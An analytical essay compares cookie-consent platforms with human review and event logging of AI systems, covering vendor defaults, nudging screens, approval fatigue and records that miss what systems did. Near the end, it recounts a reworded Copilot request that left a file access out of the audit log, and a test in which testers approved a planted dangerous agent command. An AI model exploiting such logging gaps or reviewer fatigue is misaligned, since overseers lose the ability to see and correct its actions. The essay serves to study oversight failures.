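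Many owners probably never make the calculation. *Privacy Rarely Considered* (Degeling, Holz and colleagues, 2022) studied how websites come to adopt third-party services and found that privacy is rarely considered. *How Website Owners Face Privacy Issues* (Stöver, Gerber and colleagues, 2023) analysed replies from owners who had been notified of a privacy problem on their site, and found that their circumstances and difficulties varied widely. Kusk and Nouwens (2025) interviewed website owners about their use of consent platforms. Dimova and colleagues cite that study as evidence that many owners don't know which technologies their pages contain and rely on cookie scans to comply.

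Defaults matter most for website owners who bought a consent platform to stop worrying about cookies, because they keep whatever settings the vendor chose. Owners who have weighed revenue against risk will change the settings to suit.

### The same calculation for AI review

An employer that has to review an AI system's decisions saves working time by complying weakly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system makes 100,000 decisions a year and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all properly takes 5,000 hours, which costs €150,000 at €30 an hour. If reviewers approve everything with a click, the employer saves nearly the whole amount. A €500,000 fine deters this only if the chance of being fined exceeds 30% a year (150,000 ÷ 500,000). If the chance were 2%, the fine would have to exceed €7.5 million.

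The saving grows with the number of decisions. An employer that screens 1,000 applications a year would save only €1,500, and a 0.3% chance of the same fine would cancel that out. Judging by this arithmetic alone, nominal review should be most common where AI systems decide the most cases, provided fines don't rise with the volume of decisions.

Vendors already use the size of possible fines in their marketing. Secure Privacy, which sells consent tools, mentions fines of €35 million or 7% of global turnover on its page about AI governance tools. Those are the AI Act's maximum fines for prohibited practices such as social scoring. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties, which include logging and human oversight, is €15 million or 3%. Even a €15 million fine would deter the employer in the example if the chance of receiving it exceeded 1% a year, but a first offence is unlikely to bring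 the maximum fine.

Employers also have some reason besides fines to review decisions properly, at least where their mistakes harm them. An employer that approves every rejection will turn away some good candidates and may face discrimination claims, whereas a website owner loses almost nothing when a visitor accepts tracking without wanting to.

### How much the choice of vendor predicts

If defaults and sales pitches influence what owners do, compliance should differ from vendor to vendor. It does, by a wide margin. The 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues applied its test for minimal compliance to each vendor's banners separately:

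| Vendor | Banners in the 2024 crawl | Minimally compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |
| tarteaucitron | 1,153 | 54% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |

Paying more does not reliably buy a better banner. More than half of the banners from Tarteaucitron, a free, open-source script from France, passed. Usercentrics' cheapest plan cost €50 a month at the time. Its banners include those of Cookiebot, which it had absorbed. In the 2021 experiment, Cookiebot's default banners had a more prominent accept button. InMobi now owns Quantcast's consent platform, and 8% of InMobi's banners passed.

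Nouwens and colleagues calculate that the vendor explains 17.8% of the variance in compliance. If each site's result is coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, predicting it from the average for the site's vendor instead of the overall average reduces the total squared error by 17.8%. Official guidance in the site's country reduces it by only 0.8%, and the site's popularity by 0.1%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, as is common with yes-or-no outcomes, but no other factor the researchers measured explained nearly as much as the vendor.

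The 17.8% needs a correction, however, because it appears to cover all 270,369 sites that the researchers targeted, including about 100,000 that yielded no banner. The calculation seems to count these as sites that have no vendor and fail the test. The study also lists pass rates for twenty vendors, which allow a rough calculation for banners alone. If all other banners are treated as one group, the vendor explains at least 10% of the variance. The true figure is probably higher, because the smaller vendors in that group also differ from one another.

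The sites without banners also make the weakest vendors look better than they were. Nouwens and colleagues estimate that, compared with no vendor, CookieYes raised compliance by about 5 percentage points and Osano by about 1 point. But both did worse than the banners that did not come from the twenty listed vendors, about 10% of which passed. Some of those banners were built in-house and others were bought from smaller vendors.

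The ranking still doesn't measure the effect of the products alone, because different vendors attract different customers. Shopify supplies its banner to online shops on its platform, and a shop that earns its money from sales loses less when a visitor refuses cookies than a news site that depends on advertising. A tabloid newspaper that adopted Shopify's banner might soon remove the reject option. OneTrust sells to many large companies with legal departments. Tarteaucitron is popular in France, where the regulator has been unusually active, but the study left country out of its statistical model because country overlapped too much with guidance and fines.

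### Who was behind the improvement

Dimova and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this. Using their archive of banners from 2018 to 2024, they attribute most of the improvement to website owners and find that vendors responded little to regulators.

Their main evidence is that the share of banners with a reject option rose similarly over time on sites that used a vendor and sites that had built their own. The share jumped in both groups in 2022, after the French authority fined Google and Meta for making refusal harder than acceptance. Vendors weren't responsible for the in-house banners, so something else must have led at least those sites' owners to add a reject option.

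In May 2021, noyb sent complaints to about 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, and 42% of them had fixed the problems by August. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Dimova and colleagues attribute the rise to the website owners rather than to OneTrust, because noyb had written to the owners.

Dimova and colleagues also looked for signs that vendors were pushing their customers toward compliant banners. A vendor could give new customers a better default, warn existing customers, or stop supporting banners without a reject option. Any of these should have been visible in the data, and a forced change would have improved nearly all of a vendor's banners at once. They compared new and existing customers and found no such pattern. Even in 2024, only 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's had a reject option on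 any screen.

The two studies can both be right because Nouwens and colleagues compared vendors at one moment, while Dimova and colleagues followed change over time. For example, the share of compliant banners might rise from 30% to 50% among one vendor's customers and from 5% to 25% among another's because site owners everywhere have read about the same large fine. Knowing a site's vendor would help predict whether its banner complied at either date, but the vendors would not have caused the increase.

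This reconciliation doesn't explain why the levels differ. Among sites that had a banner throughout, only 3% offered both options in September 2018. By 2024, a reject option appeared on 55% of Cookiebot's banners, 27% of those built in-house and 13% of those made with Cookies Consent, an open-source script. If nearly all the groups started close to zero, they can't all have improved by the same amount. Probably the products made a difference, and owners who cared about compliance also moved to certain vendors.

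Cookiebot's largest shift towards reject options came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general jump in 2022, which suggests that the vendor influenced it. A new default or a change in Cookiebot's advice could explain the timing, but so could an influx of careful customers. Website owners also have no control over some errors. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) notes that consent platforms sometimes record consent before the visitor has given it or after the visitor has withdrawn it.

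The similar timing of the increases is also weaker evidence than it looks. A large fine can prompt a vendor to revise its template and site owners to revise their own banners in the same month, and an archive of finished pages doesn't show who made the change. Stronger evidence would come from comparing a vendor's new customers before and after it changed its default on a known date.

Pressure on owners probably produced most of the general rise, and vendors probably had much to do with how far each group of customers got. Quantcast's March 2021 update shows that a vendor could have done more. It changed what the banner did on customers' sites in one step, while regulators would have had to send thousands of letters to achieve the same change.

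### What oversight products promise and preset

Some consent vendors now present themselves as a kind of AI company. Usercentrics, the vendor with the most banners in the 2024 crawl, writes that consent platforms increasingly mediate "AI-website exchanges". Secure Privacy's page shows how easily a vendor can turn a sales pitch about cookie fines into one about AI fines.

A promise of AI Act compliance deserves the same caution as Consent Studio's promise about privacy law. A logging tool may be able to record everything the Act requires but not do so by default. Similarly, CookiePro's free service could display a reject button, but its default banner didn't have one on the first screen. Three default settings matter most for logging.

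The simplest default setting is whether logging is on. If a product records nothing until someone enables logging, an employer may discover this only when an applicant complains. A website owner can fix a consent banner in an afternoon and comply from then on, but nobody can recreate missing logs of past decisions. A product that starts recording as soon as the AI system runs avoids this risk but stores more personal data.

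The second default setting is how long logs are kept. Suppose a tool deletes entries after 30 days. That may be enough for engineers looking for faults, but the AI Act requires at least six months. If a rejected job applicant complains two months later, the record will be gone. The employer has broken a clear rule by leaving the default unchanged, much as a website owner did by installing a banner with a hidden reject option.

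Sampling is harder to notice. Tools that trace software often store only a share of what they see, because full records are expensive and a sample is enough to reveal slow or faulty components. If a tool keeps 10% of cases, nine in ten applicants have no record at all. If it samples individual steps and keeps 90% of them, a decision that takes five steps has a complete record only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A dashboard could still show a steady stream of entries. These settings are hypothetical, but an engineer could reasonably choose either one, and both would be poor choices for an employer that must explain a particular decision.

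An AI logging vendor's interests may differ from a consent vendor's. A vendor that charges by the amount of data stored earns more when customers log everything, so its product might log a lot by default, and the pressure to cut back would come from customers' budgets. A vendor that charges a flat fee has the opposite incentive, because it pays for every extra month of storage. A product's pricing could therefore be a better guide to its default settings than its compliance claims are.

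No one seems to have tested commercial logging and review products the way Toth and colleagues tested consent platforms. The closest work is *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum report on AI governance tools, from questionnaires to software, published or promoted mainly by governments and international organisations. It covered 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic when used to assess AI systems. The main concern was the use of fairness and explainability measures outside the setting they were made for.

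This result is weak evidence of how many commercial products are faulty. The tools were mostly public guidance rather than software for sale, and a tool counted towards the 38% even if it only mentioned one of the three measures. But the review found weaknesses that would matter in a commercial product too. According to Kaye and Dixon, some tools lacked complete documentation, testing requirements, or any redress when something went wrong. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* adds that some organisations used tools that didn't suit their AI systems. Kaye and Dixon warn that such tools can create false confidence. A consent platform gives the same false confidence to a site owner whose banner fails.

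There were also conflicts of interest. VentureBeat reports that companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the methods while also building many of the AI systems that the methods assess. The company that supplies a method may therefore also have built the system being assessed, whereas a consent platform vendor's conflict comes from wanting to please a customer who profits when visitors accept cookies.

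An installation test would catch bad presets but could miss problems that arise in use. Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, studied how tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore worked in practice and concluded that some shortcomings may become visible only then. A researcher could install a review tool on a test system and check in an hour whether it logs overrides and how long it keeps those records. To find out whether recruiters at a busy company ever override anything, the researcher would need access to that company.

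Oversight products may be difficult to study. Toth and colleagues got access to most of their ten services because anyone could sign up online, while vendors that sold through sales teams refused or ignored them. Oversight products for large employers will probably be sold through sales teams, and they have no public screen for a crawler to visit. Their defaults are still likely to end up in customers' records, just as Quantcast's list of 542 companies ended up on nearly every site that used its banner.

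## Screens that steer the person who decides

In experiments, most people answer a cookie banner with whatever is on the first screen, so a weak default banner can do harm by putting the reject option on a later one. People who review an AI system's output also work from a screen that another company designed, and experiments have begun to show how they behave.

### How banner design changes the answer

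After their 2019 crawl, Nouwens and colleagues ran an experiment with 40 people, mostly students. They chose participants in the United States because in Europe, real banners would have appeared on top of the experimental ones. Each participant installed a browser extension that put a consent banner on every fourth page they opened during normal browsing. The banners came in eight designs, and each participant answered each design up to four times. The researchers compared how often people clicked "Accept all" on each design.

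| Change to the first screen | Effect on acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reject option removed, banner blocks the page | +22 |
| Reject option removed, banner leaves the page usable | +23 |
| List of purposes added | −9 |
| List of companies added | −20 |
| Both lists added | −12 |

When the first screen had no reject option, participants could still refuse by opening a second screen, but few did. Some said afterwards that the banner had "forced them to accept". Participants ignored the non-blocking banner 106 times and the blocking one 28 times, but blocking the page made no difference to the answers they gave.

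The lists lowered acceptance even though only 17 of the 1,280 answers picked out particular purposes or companies. Just seeing the companies' names may have put people off, since the researchers had deliberately included unfamiliar foreign firms and some gibberish.

The estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. For the blocking banner, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 29 points. But *SoK* (2023), a review of studies on internet privacy rules, reports a similar effect of 20 to 30 points from removing the reject option.

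Pre-ticked boxes can have a much larger effect. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested banners on a working website. In one comparison, acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected, according to the summary by Nouwens and colleagues. Most visitors evidently kept the default settings. The 40 Americans usually did too, though their banner had every switch off by default. They submitted detailed preferences 124 times and left every switch off in 103 of them.

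The evidence on button colour conflicts. *(Un)informed Consent* reports that highlighting the accept button or pre-ticking boxes substantially affects acceptance, while *SoK* concludes that highlighting does not significantly increase it. The first finding covers both techniques together, and the pre-ticked boxes may account for most of the effect. Experiments also test only a few of the possible designs. Grossman and colleagues cite an experiment that used a blue accept button but never varied the shade, the text colour or the look of the reject button. They add that any effect of colour is harder to detect because some people accept out of habit.

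The Danish authority treats a green accept button as an impermissible nudge, but Nouwens and colleagues found that few other regulators express a view on colour. A banner that fails a compliance test only because its reject button is paler may mislead far fewer people than one with no reject button on the first screen.

### What came after pre-ticked boxes

Once regulators and courts made clear that implied consent and pre-ticked boxes were illegal, other practices spread. Nouwens and colleagues name two: claiming a legitimate interest instead of asking for consent, and "pay or OK", which makes visitors choose between tracking and a fee. They found "pay or OK" mainly in Germany.

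*When the Abyss Looks Back* used a crawler called UMBRA to look for newer practices. UMBRA clicks through banners and compares the cookies present before and after each answer. It visited 14,000 sites between January and October 2025 but found banners on only about 1,960, including 838 in the EU sample.

Many EU banners made it difficult or impossible to withdraw consent. UMBRA found no way to withdraw it on 358 of the 838 EU banners (43%). Another 275 allowed withdrawal but met the study's definition of "hard". The paper gives this second figure as 57%, apparently counting only the 480 banners that allowed withdrawal. Together, the two groups make up 76% of the EU banners. However, the definition of "hard" is broad enough to include any banner whose first screen doesn't mention that visitors can change their minds, as well as those where withdrawing takes more clicks than accepting did.

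Charging users to refuse was less common, appearing on 72 EU banners (9%). The German site hoerzu.de charged €4, and the Spanish news site El Confidencial €36. Publishers defend the fee as the price of an ad-free alternative. Singh, Jin and Kim, who built UMBRA, argue that consent isn't freely given if refusing costs money.

On 196 EU banners (23%), refusing did not stop the site from setting cookies. UMBRA clicked the reject option, waited 30 seconds and checked what the browser had stored. This test probably overstates the problem because, as described, it counts any cookie, even a strictly necessary one that only records the refusal.

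These practices don't appear to have replaced the older ones. The study reports that no banner highlighted its accept button or hid refusal behind a settings button, but these zeros are hard to believe. The same study flags 518 EU banners because refusing took more clicks than accepting or was less visible, and it links two vendors, Didomi and OneTrust, to highlighted accept buttons. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites earlier research on the 500 most popular German websites, where 86% of those with a reject option used visual nudging towards acceptance. UMBRA's colour test probably missed many cases because it relies on a fixed contrast threshold.

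### Reviewers and the machine's suggestion

A recruiter who checks an AI system's ranking usually sees it before forming an opinion. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, can then lead the recruiter to accept the ranking by default, just as a user might leave a pre-ticked box ticked.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based on patient descriptions, and their accuracy dropped when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A vendor might well add such an explanation to a review screen in good faith.

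A larger experiment, on hiring and lending, had more complicated results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran it with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed adding task and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

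About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Even with that warning, the professionals followed the generic system as often as others followed the fair one. Those who decided without either system tended to favour women. Those with the fair system showed no such preference, and those with the generic system tended to favour men, so human review had not cancelled out the system's bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the results for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

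However, the professionals often rejected the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

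A log full of overrides is therefore not proof of good review, because a reviewer can let a discriminatory recommendation through and overturn a fair one. The 13 professionals who were interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job. Twelve decisions are also too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show what happens to a reviewer on the two-hundredth application of the day.

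### Approval fatigue

AI agents provide better evidence on repetition. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and may do so dozens of times in a working day. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93% and Anthropic's term for the result, "approval fatigue". The underlying process is habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it.

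A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Carelessness shows in how reviewers respond to the dangerous one, and Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

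Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to show manual review at its worst. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. The decline over a session may partly be a selection effect, since people who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But these objections would have to account for a very large failure, because even at the early catch rate of 17%, about five in six dangerous commands got through.

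Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single commands. Plans come up less often and describe the work at a level a person can judge. Not all of the difference is due to attention, though, because a user may reject a safe plan just to ask for a different approach.

Many users also reduce the number of requests they see. Anthropic reports that 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users seem to do this more as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber reports that the share exceeds 40% by about 750 sessions. Some of this may be justified trust,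 as users learn which tasks the agent handles well.

### One answer or any fast answer

A website earns more when visitors accept cookies, so its owner has a motive to steer them. A programmer gains nothing by approving a command that deletes their own files, and the prompt's designer doesn't want that either, but seeing the prompt repeatedly is enough to make the programmer's review fail. We would not have predicted this from the history of consent banners, where somebody usually profited from the failure.

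Employers fall somewhere in between. A company that pays people to review AI decisions saves money when they work quickly, whether they accept or override. But accepting and overriding rarely take the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds and overriding it takes three minutes, because the reviewer has to write down a reason. A recruiter with 200 applications a day would need about 33 minutes to accept every recommendation, but 90 minutes if they overrode 20 of them. Wherever overriding takes longer, an employer who only wants speed will in practice reward acceptance.

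The UK Home Office's IPIC tool ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases") has this imbalance. It recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests.

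The Home Office disputes that the tool pushes staff towards a particular answer. In a case before the ICO, the British data protection regulator, the department said it sets no targets for acceptance or rejection and encourages staff to reject recommendations they find inappropriate. Both accounts can be accurate, because an employer can get more acceptances without a target if accepting takes less work.

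Sometimes an employer does want one particular answer. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system matched tax and welfare records and issued debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded the number issued over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

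These two cases closely resemble the consent banner because the organisation running the review had a reason to prefer one result. That motive is weaker in ordinary recruitment, since a company that wrongly rejects good candidates also harms itself. The pressure on recruiters to accept the system's recommendation will come mostly from the time it takes to override it.

### What to expect in review screens

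Unequal effort will probably be the most common fault. It had a large effect in the banner experiments, it already exists in IPIC, and it can arise unintentionally. A vendor has a good reason to ask users to explain each override, because the employer may have to defend it later. Acceptances can need defending too, but asking for a reason every time would use up most of the time the employer hoped to save. The wish to save time may also lead to accepted recommendations becoming final sooner than rejected ones, much as websites make consent easier to give than to withdraw.

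Most review screens will also show the AI system's answer first, because a reviewer who has to judge each case before seeing that answer does nearly all the work the employer bought the system to avoid. Supporting material, such as the full CV, may be behind a link. If recruiters behave like the people in the banner experiment, who seldom opened a second screen, many will decide from the summary alone.

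When reviewers have many cases to decide, vendors are likely to offer an equivalent of "Accept all" that approves many at once. The Claude Code figures show that users readily adopt such shortcuts. For high-risk systems, a button that approves 50 rejections at once would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, so vendors may prefer softer versions, such as pre-selecting every case in a list and asking for one confirmation.

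By contrast, nearly all review tools will probably have an override button. Article 14 calls for the ability to override, a buyer can check for the button during a sales demonstration, and it affects the employer little if reviewers seldom use it. Finding one in the first inspections will tell inspectors little about whether reviewers feel free to press it.

Colour tricks should matter less than they do on websites. The evidence that they work is mixed even among visitors who see a banner once, and a recruiter who uses the same screen all day soon learns where both buttons are. Overrides that do nothing are also unlikely to be deliberate, because an employer gains little from letting a reviewer spend three minutes on a decision that the system then ignores, but faulty software could still cause them.

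If a recruiter has to clear 200 applications a day and an override takes as long as 18 acceptances, each disagreement with the system makes it harder to finish on time. The employer creates this pressure through its targets, so someone who inspects only the vendor's software won't find it.

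## Records that do not match what the system did

A visitor who clicks the reject option expects the tracking to stop. Consent platforms nearly always record the refusal correctly, but some tracking continues on most of the websites researchers have tested. Anyone who checked only the stored record would miss this tracking.

### Correct records, continued tracking

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) compared what visitors chose with what consent platforms stored. The researchers' crawler found 1,426 European websites whose banners used the advertising industry's framework. On each site, it queried the platform for the visitor's consent status, as an advertiser would. On 141 of the sites (10%), the platform returned consent before the visitor had clicked anything. The researchers then refused consent by hand on 508 sites, and 27 of those sites (5%) stored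 a full acceptance.

The study found suspected violations on 304 of 560 sites (54%), mostly involving what visitors could see. Of those 304 sites, 236 had pre-ticked options and another 38 offered no way to refuse. The study flagged the remaining 30 only for what the platform stored. The 5% figure is conservative, because the researchers counted a refusal as ignored only if the platform had stored consent to all five purposes that the framework then listed.

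A stored answer doesn't show what the site does next. Bouhoula and colleagues tested what sites do after a rejection by clicking the reject option on 16,231 sites, browsing a few more pages and classifying the cookies that appeared. They found advertising or analytics cookies on 65.4% of the sites. Their software sometimes misjudges a cookie, so they counted a site only if it had at least two such cookies. They also checked 500 sites by hand. The crawler had flagged 54 of these, 49 of them correctly, and had missed another 29.

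Among sites that used the advertising industry's framework, the share was even higher, at 82%. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3 of 150 such sites (2%) stored an acceptance after a refusal. If both results held for the same sites, about 80% of them would have recorded the refusal correctly and set tracking cookies anyway. The two teams chose their sites differently and worked a year apart, but those differences probably don't explain most of a gap this large.

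Popular sites offered a reject option more often than unpopular ones, but they also ignored refusals more often. Among the most popular sites that Bouhoula and colleagues tested, 45% of banners with an accept button also had a reject option, compared with 36% among the least popular. Of the sites with a reject option, 70% of the most popular ignored a refusal, compared with 57% of the least popular. Popular sites probably carry more advertising and have more lawyers, which would explain both results.

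The highest failure rate comes from *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025), which used a tool called ConsentChk to compare every cookie a site uses with the banner's own list. The study ran the tool in October 2024 on English-language sites with banners from OneTrust or Cookiebot, and could test the settings menu on 1,312 of the 1,793 sites it found. For a visitor in Ireland who rejected everything optional, 96% of sites had at least one mismatch. The browser sent cookies that the banner didn't list on 90% of sites, and cookies that the visitor had rejected on 86%.

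The researchers pooled the results of ten visits to each site and failed a site for a single stray cookie. The 96% figure therefore shows how rare faultless sites are, but not how much tracking continued on the others. Tang and colleagues also point out that a mismatch with the banner isn't always illegal.

### When visitors change their minds

Consent is harder to withdraw than to refuse. Kancherla and colleagues visited 158 of the world's most popular sites from within the EU and looked for a way to withdraw consent. Nine sites had none, a far smaller share than the 43% of EU banners on which the UMBRA crawler found no way to withdraw. The difference is presumably because a person finds links that a crawler misses. Another 32 sites sent visitors elsewhere, for example to their browser settings or an email address.

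After the researchers withdrew consent, advertising or analytics cookies remained on 69 of the 120 sites (58%) where they could do so through the site itself. The stored records were also less reliable after withdrawal than after a simple refusal. Of 136 sites that used the industry framework and allowed withdrawal, 17 still reported consent, and 15 of those had not updated the record at all.

Some sites kept two conflicting records of the user's answer. On reuters.com, the consent platform returned a refusal when a script queried it, while a copy in the browser's storage still showed acceptance. On aol.com, the platform returned consent, while the cookie held a refusal. An auditor's conclusion about either site would depend on which record the auditor checked.

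The most common failure was that companies told of a visitor's acceptance were not told of the withdrawal. This happened to at least one company on 101 of the 136 sites (74%), and to all of them on 45 of those sites. These companies still have a record of consent that was accurate when they received it. Kancherla and colleagues warn that they could show it to a regulator as "a false proof of consent". The 74% may be too high, because the researchers could not see messages between servers and did not track companies that had subscribed to updates from the consent platform.

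An employer's records can conflict in the same way. Suppose a recruiter approves an AI system's proposal to reject an applicant, then reverses the decision an hour later. The review tool logs both steps. But the software that sends letters receives only the approval, so it sends the applicant a rejection and logs that a recruiter approved it. The applicant loses the job even though both logs accurately record the messages each system received.

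### Trackers and AI systems that nobody listed

Tang and colleagues looked for causes in the documentation of OneTrust and Cookiebot, and in sites that had failed. They conclude that most undeclared cookies come from an incomplete list. The scanner misses trackers added since the last scan and content that loads only in some circumstances, such as an embedded YouTube video on a page it didn't open. Site owners are supposed to add these by hand but often don't. Cookiebot charges more for scanning more pages, which gives owners a reason to scan fewer.

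A governance platform's inventory of AI systems can go out of date for the same reason. Suppose an employer lists its systems in March. In June, the supplier of its recruitment software adds a feature that summarises CVs, and recruiters start reading the summaries before they look at the candidate ranking. Nobody adds the feature to the inventory because the employer didn't buy a new product. The ranking system's event log is still a complete record of that system, but it omits the summaries that also influenced the hiring decision.

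A more complete list can make an organisation look worse. Tang and colleagues found that sites declared more of their cookies to visitors in the EU and the UK than to visitors elsewhere, but a larger share of the cookies there counted as ignored rejections. Visitors can reject only the cookies on the list, so when a site lists a cookie but sets it regardless of the visitor's choice, the failure changes from an undeclared cookie to an ignored rejection. Similarly, an employer that extends logging to AI systems it had overlooked will record more faults than one that never looked for such systems. An inspector who ranked companies by logged faults would favour the employer that never looked.

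### Wrong labels

If the site owner or the vendor's database labels an advertising cookie "strictly necessary", a visitor's refusal does not block it. On cambridge.org, Tang and colleagues found a Google Analytics cookie in two categories, one that was always on and one that visitors could reject. Such contradictions appeared on 3% of sites, while on about 10% the owner had set a category of unnecessary cookies to "always active".

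People rely on labels to read event logs too, because nobody reads 100,000 entries one by one. Suppose a review tool releases any case that has waited 48 hours and labels it "review completed", the same label it uses when a recruiter has decided. The monthly report would show that people had reviewed every case. A check for missing entries would not reveal the error. Someone would have to notice that many reviews ended exactly 48 hours after they began.

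The incentive to mislabel is weaker for AI logs than for website cookies. A website owner earns money by moving an advertising cookie into the "necessary" category. An employer gains from a misleading label mainly when an outsider asks for the log, and its own engineers need accurate labels to find faults. But a label like "review completed" can mislead even if nobody meant it to. A developer may have chosen it to track the length of the queue, and a compliance officer may later read it as proof of human oversight.

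### Actions before the record begins

A consent platform can block only the scripts that load after its own and that a developer has marked. Tang and colleagues think mistakes in this setup cause most ignored rejections. When they rejected performance cookies on scientificamerican.com, for example, Google Analytics still loaded. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 73% of 48,843 sites with a banner set advertising or analytics cookies before the visitor clicked anything.

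An event log similarly covers only what happens after the logging component starts. A recruitment system might discard CVs that it can't read or that lack a required qualification, then pass the rest to a ranking model. If logging begins with the ranking, the discarded applicants have no entry. An AI agent may also read files or load notes from previous tasks before its first logged step.

A site can accurately record a visitor's cookie choice while the browser still sends trackers cookies that the visitor accepted earlier on other sites. Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, accepted the banners on one set of websites and then visited a second set with the same browser. On about half of the sites in the second set, the browser sent trackers at least one cookie from the first set before the visitor had answered the new banner. Rejecting that banner had no immediate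 effect, but after a page reload the browser stopped sending a quarter of these cookies on average.

Most of these sites had not set the cookie themselves, so a test that starts each visit with an empty browser would miss the problem. AI systems that keep a memory between tasks could have the same problem. If an agent notes during one task that an applicant was "unreliable" and uses the note in another task a month later, the second task's log may contain the conclusion but not its source.

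Buying a consent platform seems to improve what visitors can see more than it reduces this kind of tracking. Kancherla and colleagues found a quick way to withdraw consent on 43 of 56 popular sites with a platform they could identify, but on only 32 of 105 without one. Yet Rasaii and colleagues found that sites with a vendor's banner sent 6.9 times as many of the carried-over cookies as sites that built their own. The platform may not be the cause, since sites with many advertising partners have more reason to buy one.

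### What happens outside the system

After a visitor refuses consent, a site still sends its usual requests to advertising companies, with a flag attached, and relies on those companies to discard the data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls this a fundamental design flaw of online advertising.

Opt-out signals often don't reach advertising companies. *One String to Rule Them All* measured how far these signals travelled in 2025 in California, where the law lets people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. On sites that supported the advertising industry's two American formats, 82.7% of advertising companies never received a signal in either of them. The researchers then forced every page to give the correct opt-out answer to any script that requested it. Of the 20 busiest companies that received the signal in at least 1% of requests, half still received it in less than 10%.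 Some companies may use a format that the researchers didn't recognise, and some may lawfully receive the data under a contract with the site.

Companies that receive an opt-out signal also disagree about what it requires. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that a March 2026 audit by the privacy organisation webXray concluded that Google ignored browser opt-out signals 86% of the time, Meta 69% and Microsoft 50%. All three companies dispute this. Meta argues that the signal restricts the sharing of data but not its collection, and Microsoft says that some of its cookies are needed for operational purposes. A complete record of the traffic doesn't settle such a dispute, because the parties agree on much of what was sent but disagree about what it meant.

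AI products also pass work to other companies. A CV-ranking system may send a CV's text to a hosted language model, check qualifications against a database and get a test score from a third supplier. Its own log might show only that each call succeeded. Only the suppliers would then have the contents of the requests and replies, if they kept them. The AI Act's retention duties cover logs under the provider's or deployer's control, so an employer could comply and still be unable to find out why an applicant's test score was low.

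At least one widely used AI product has left such gaps. The security researcher Zack Korman reported in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025) that a small change in the wording of a request let Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, summarise a company file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Microsoft fixed the fault but did not plan to notify its customers, who might therefore treat incomplete older logs as complete. The case shows that a user can cause a gap by accident and that a customer has little chance of noticing it, though one case doesn't show how common such faults are.

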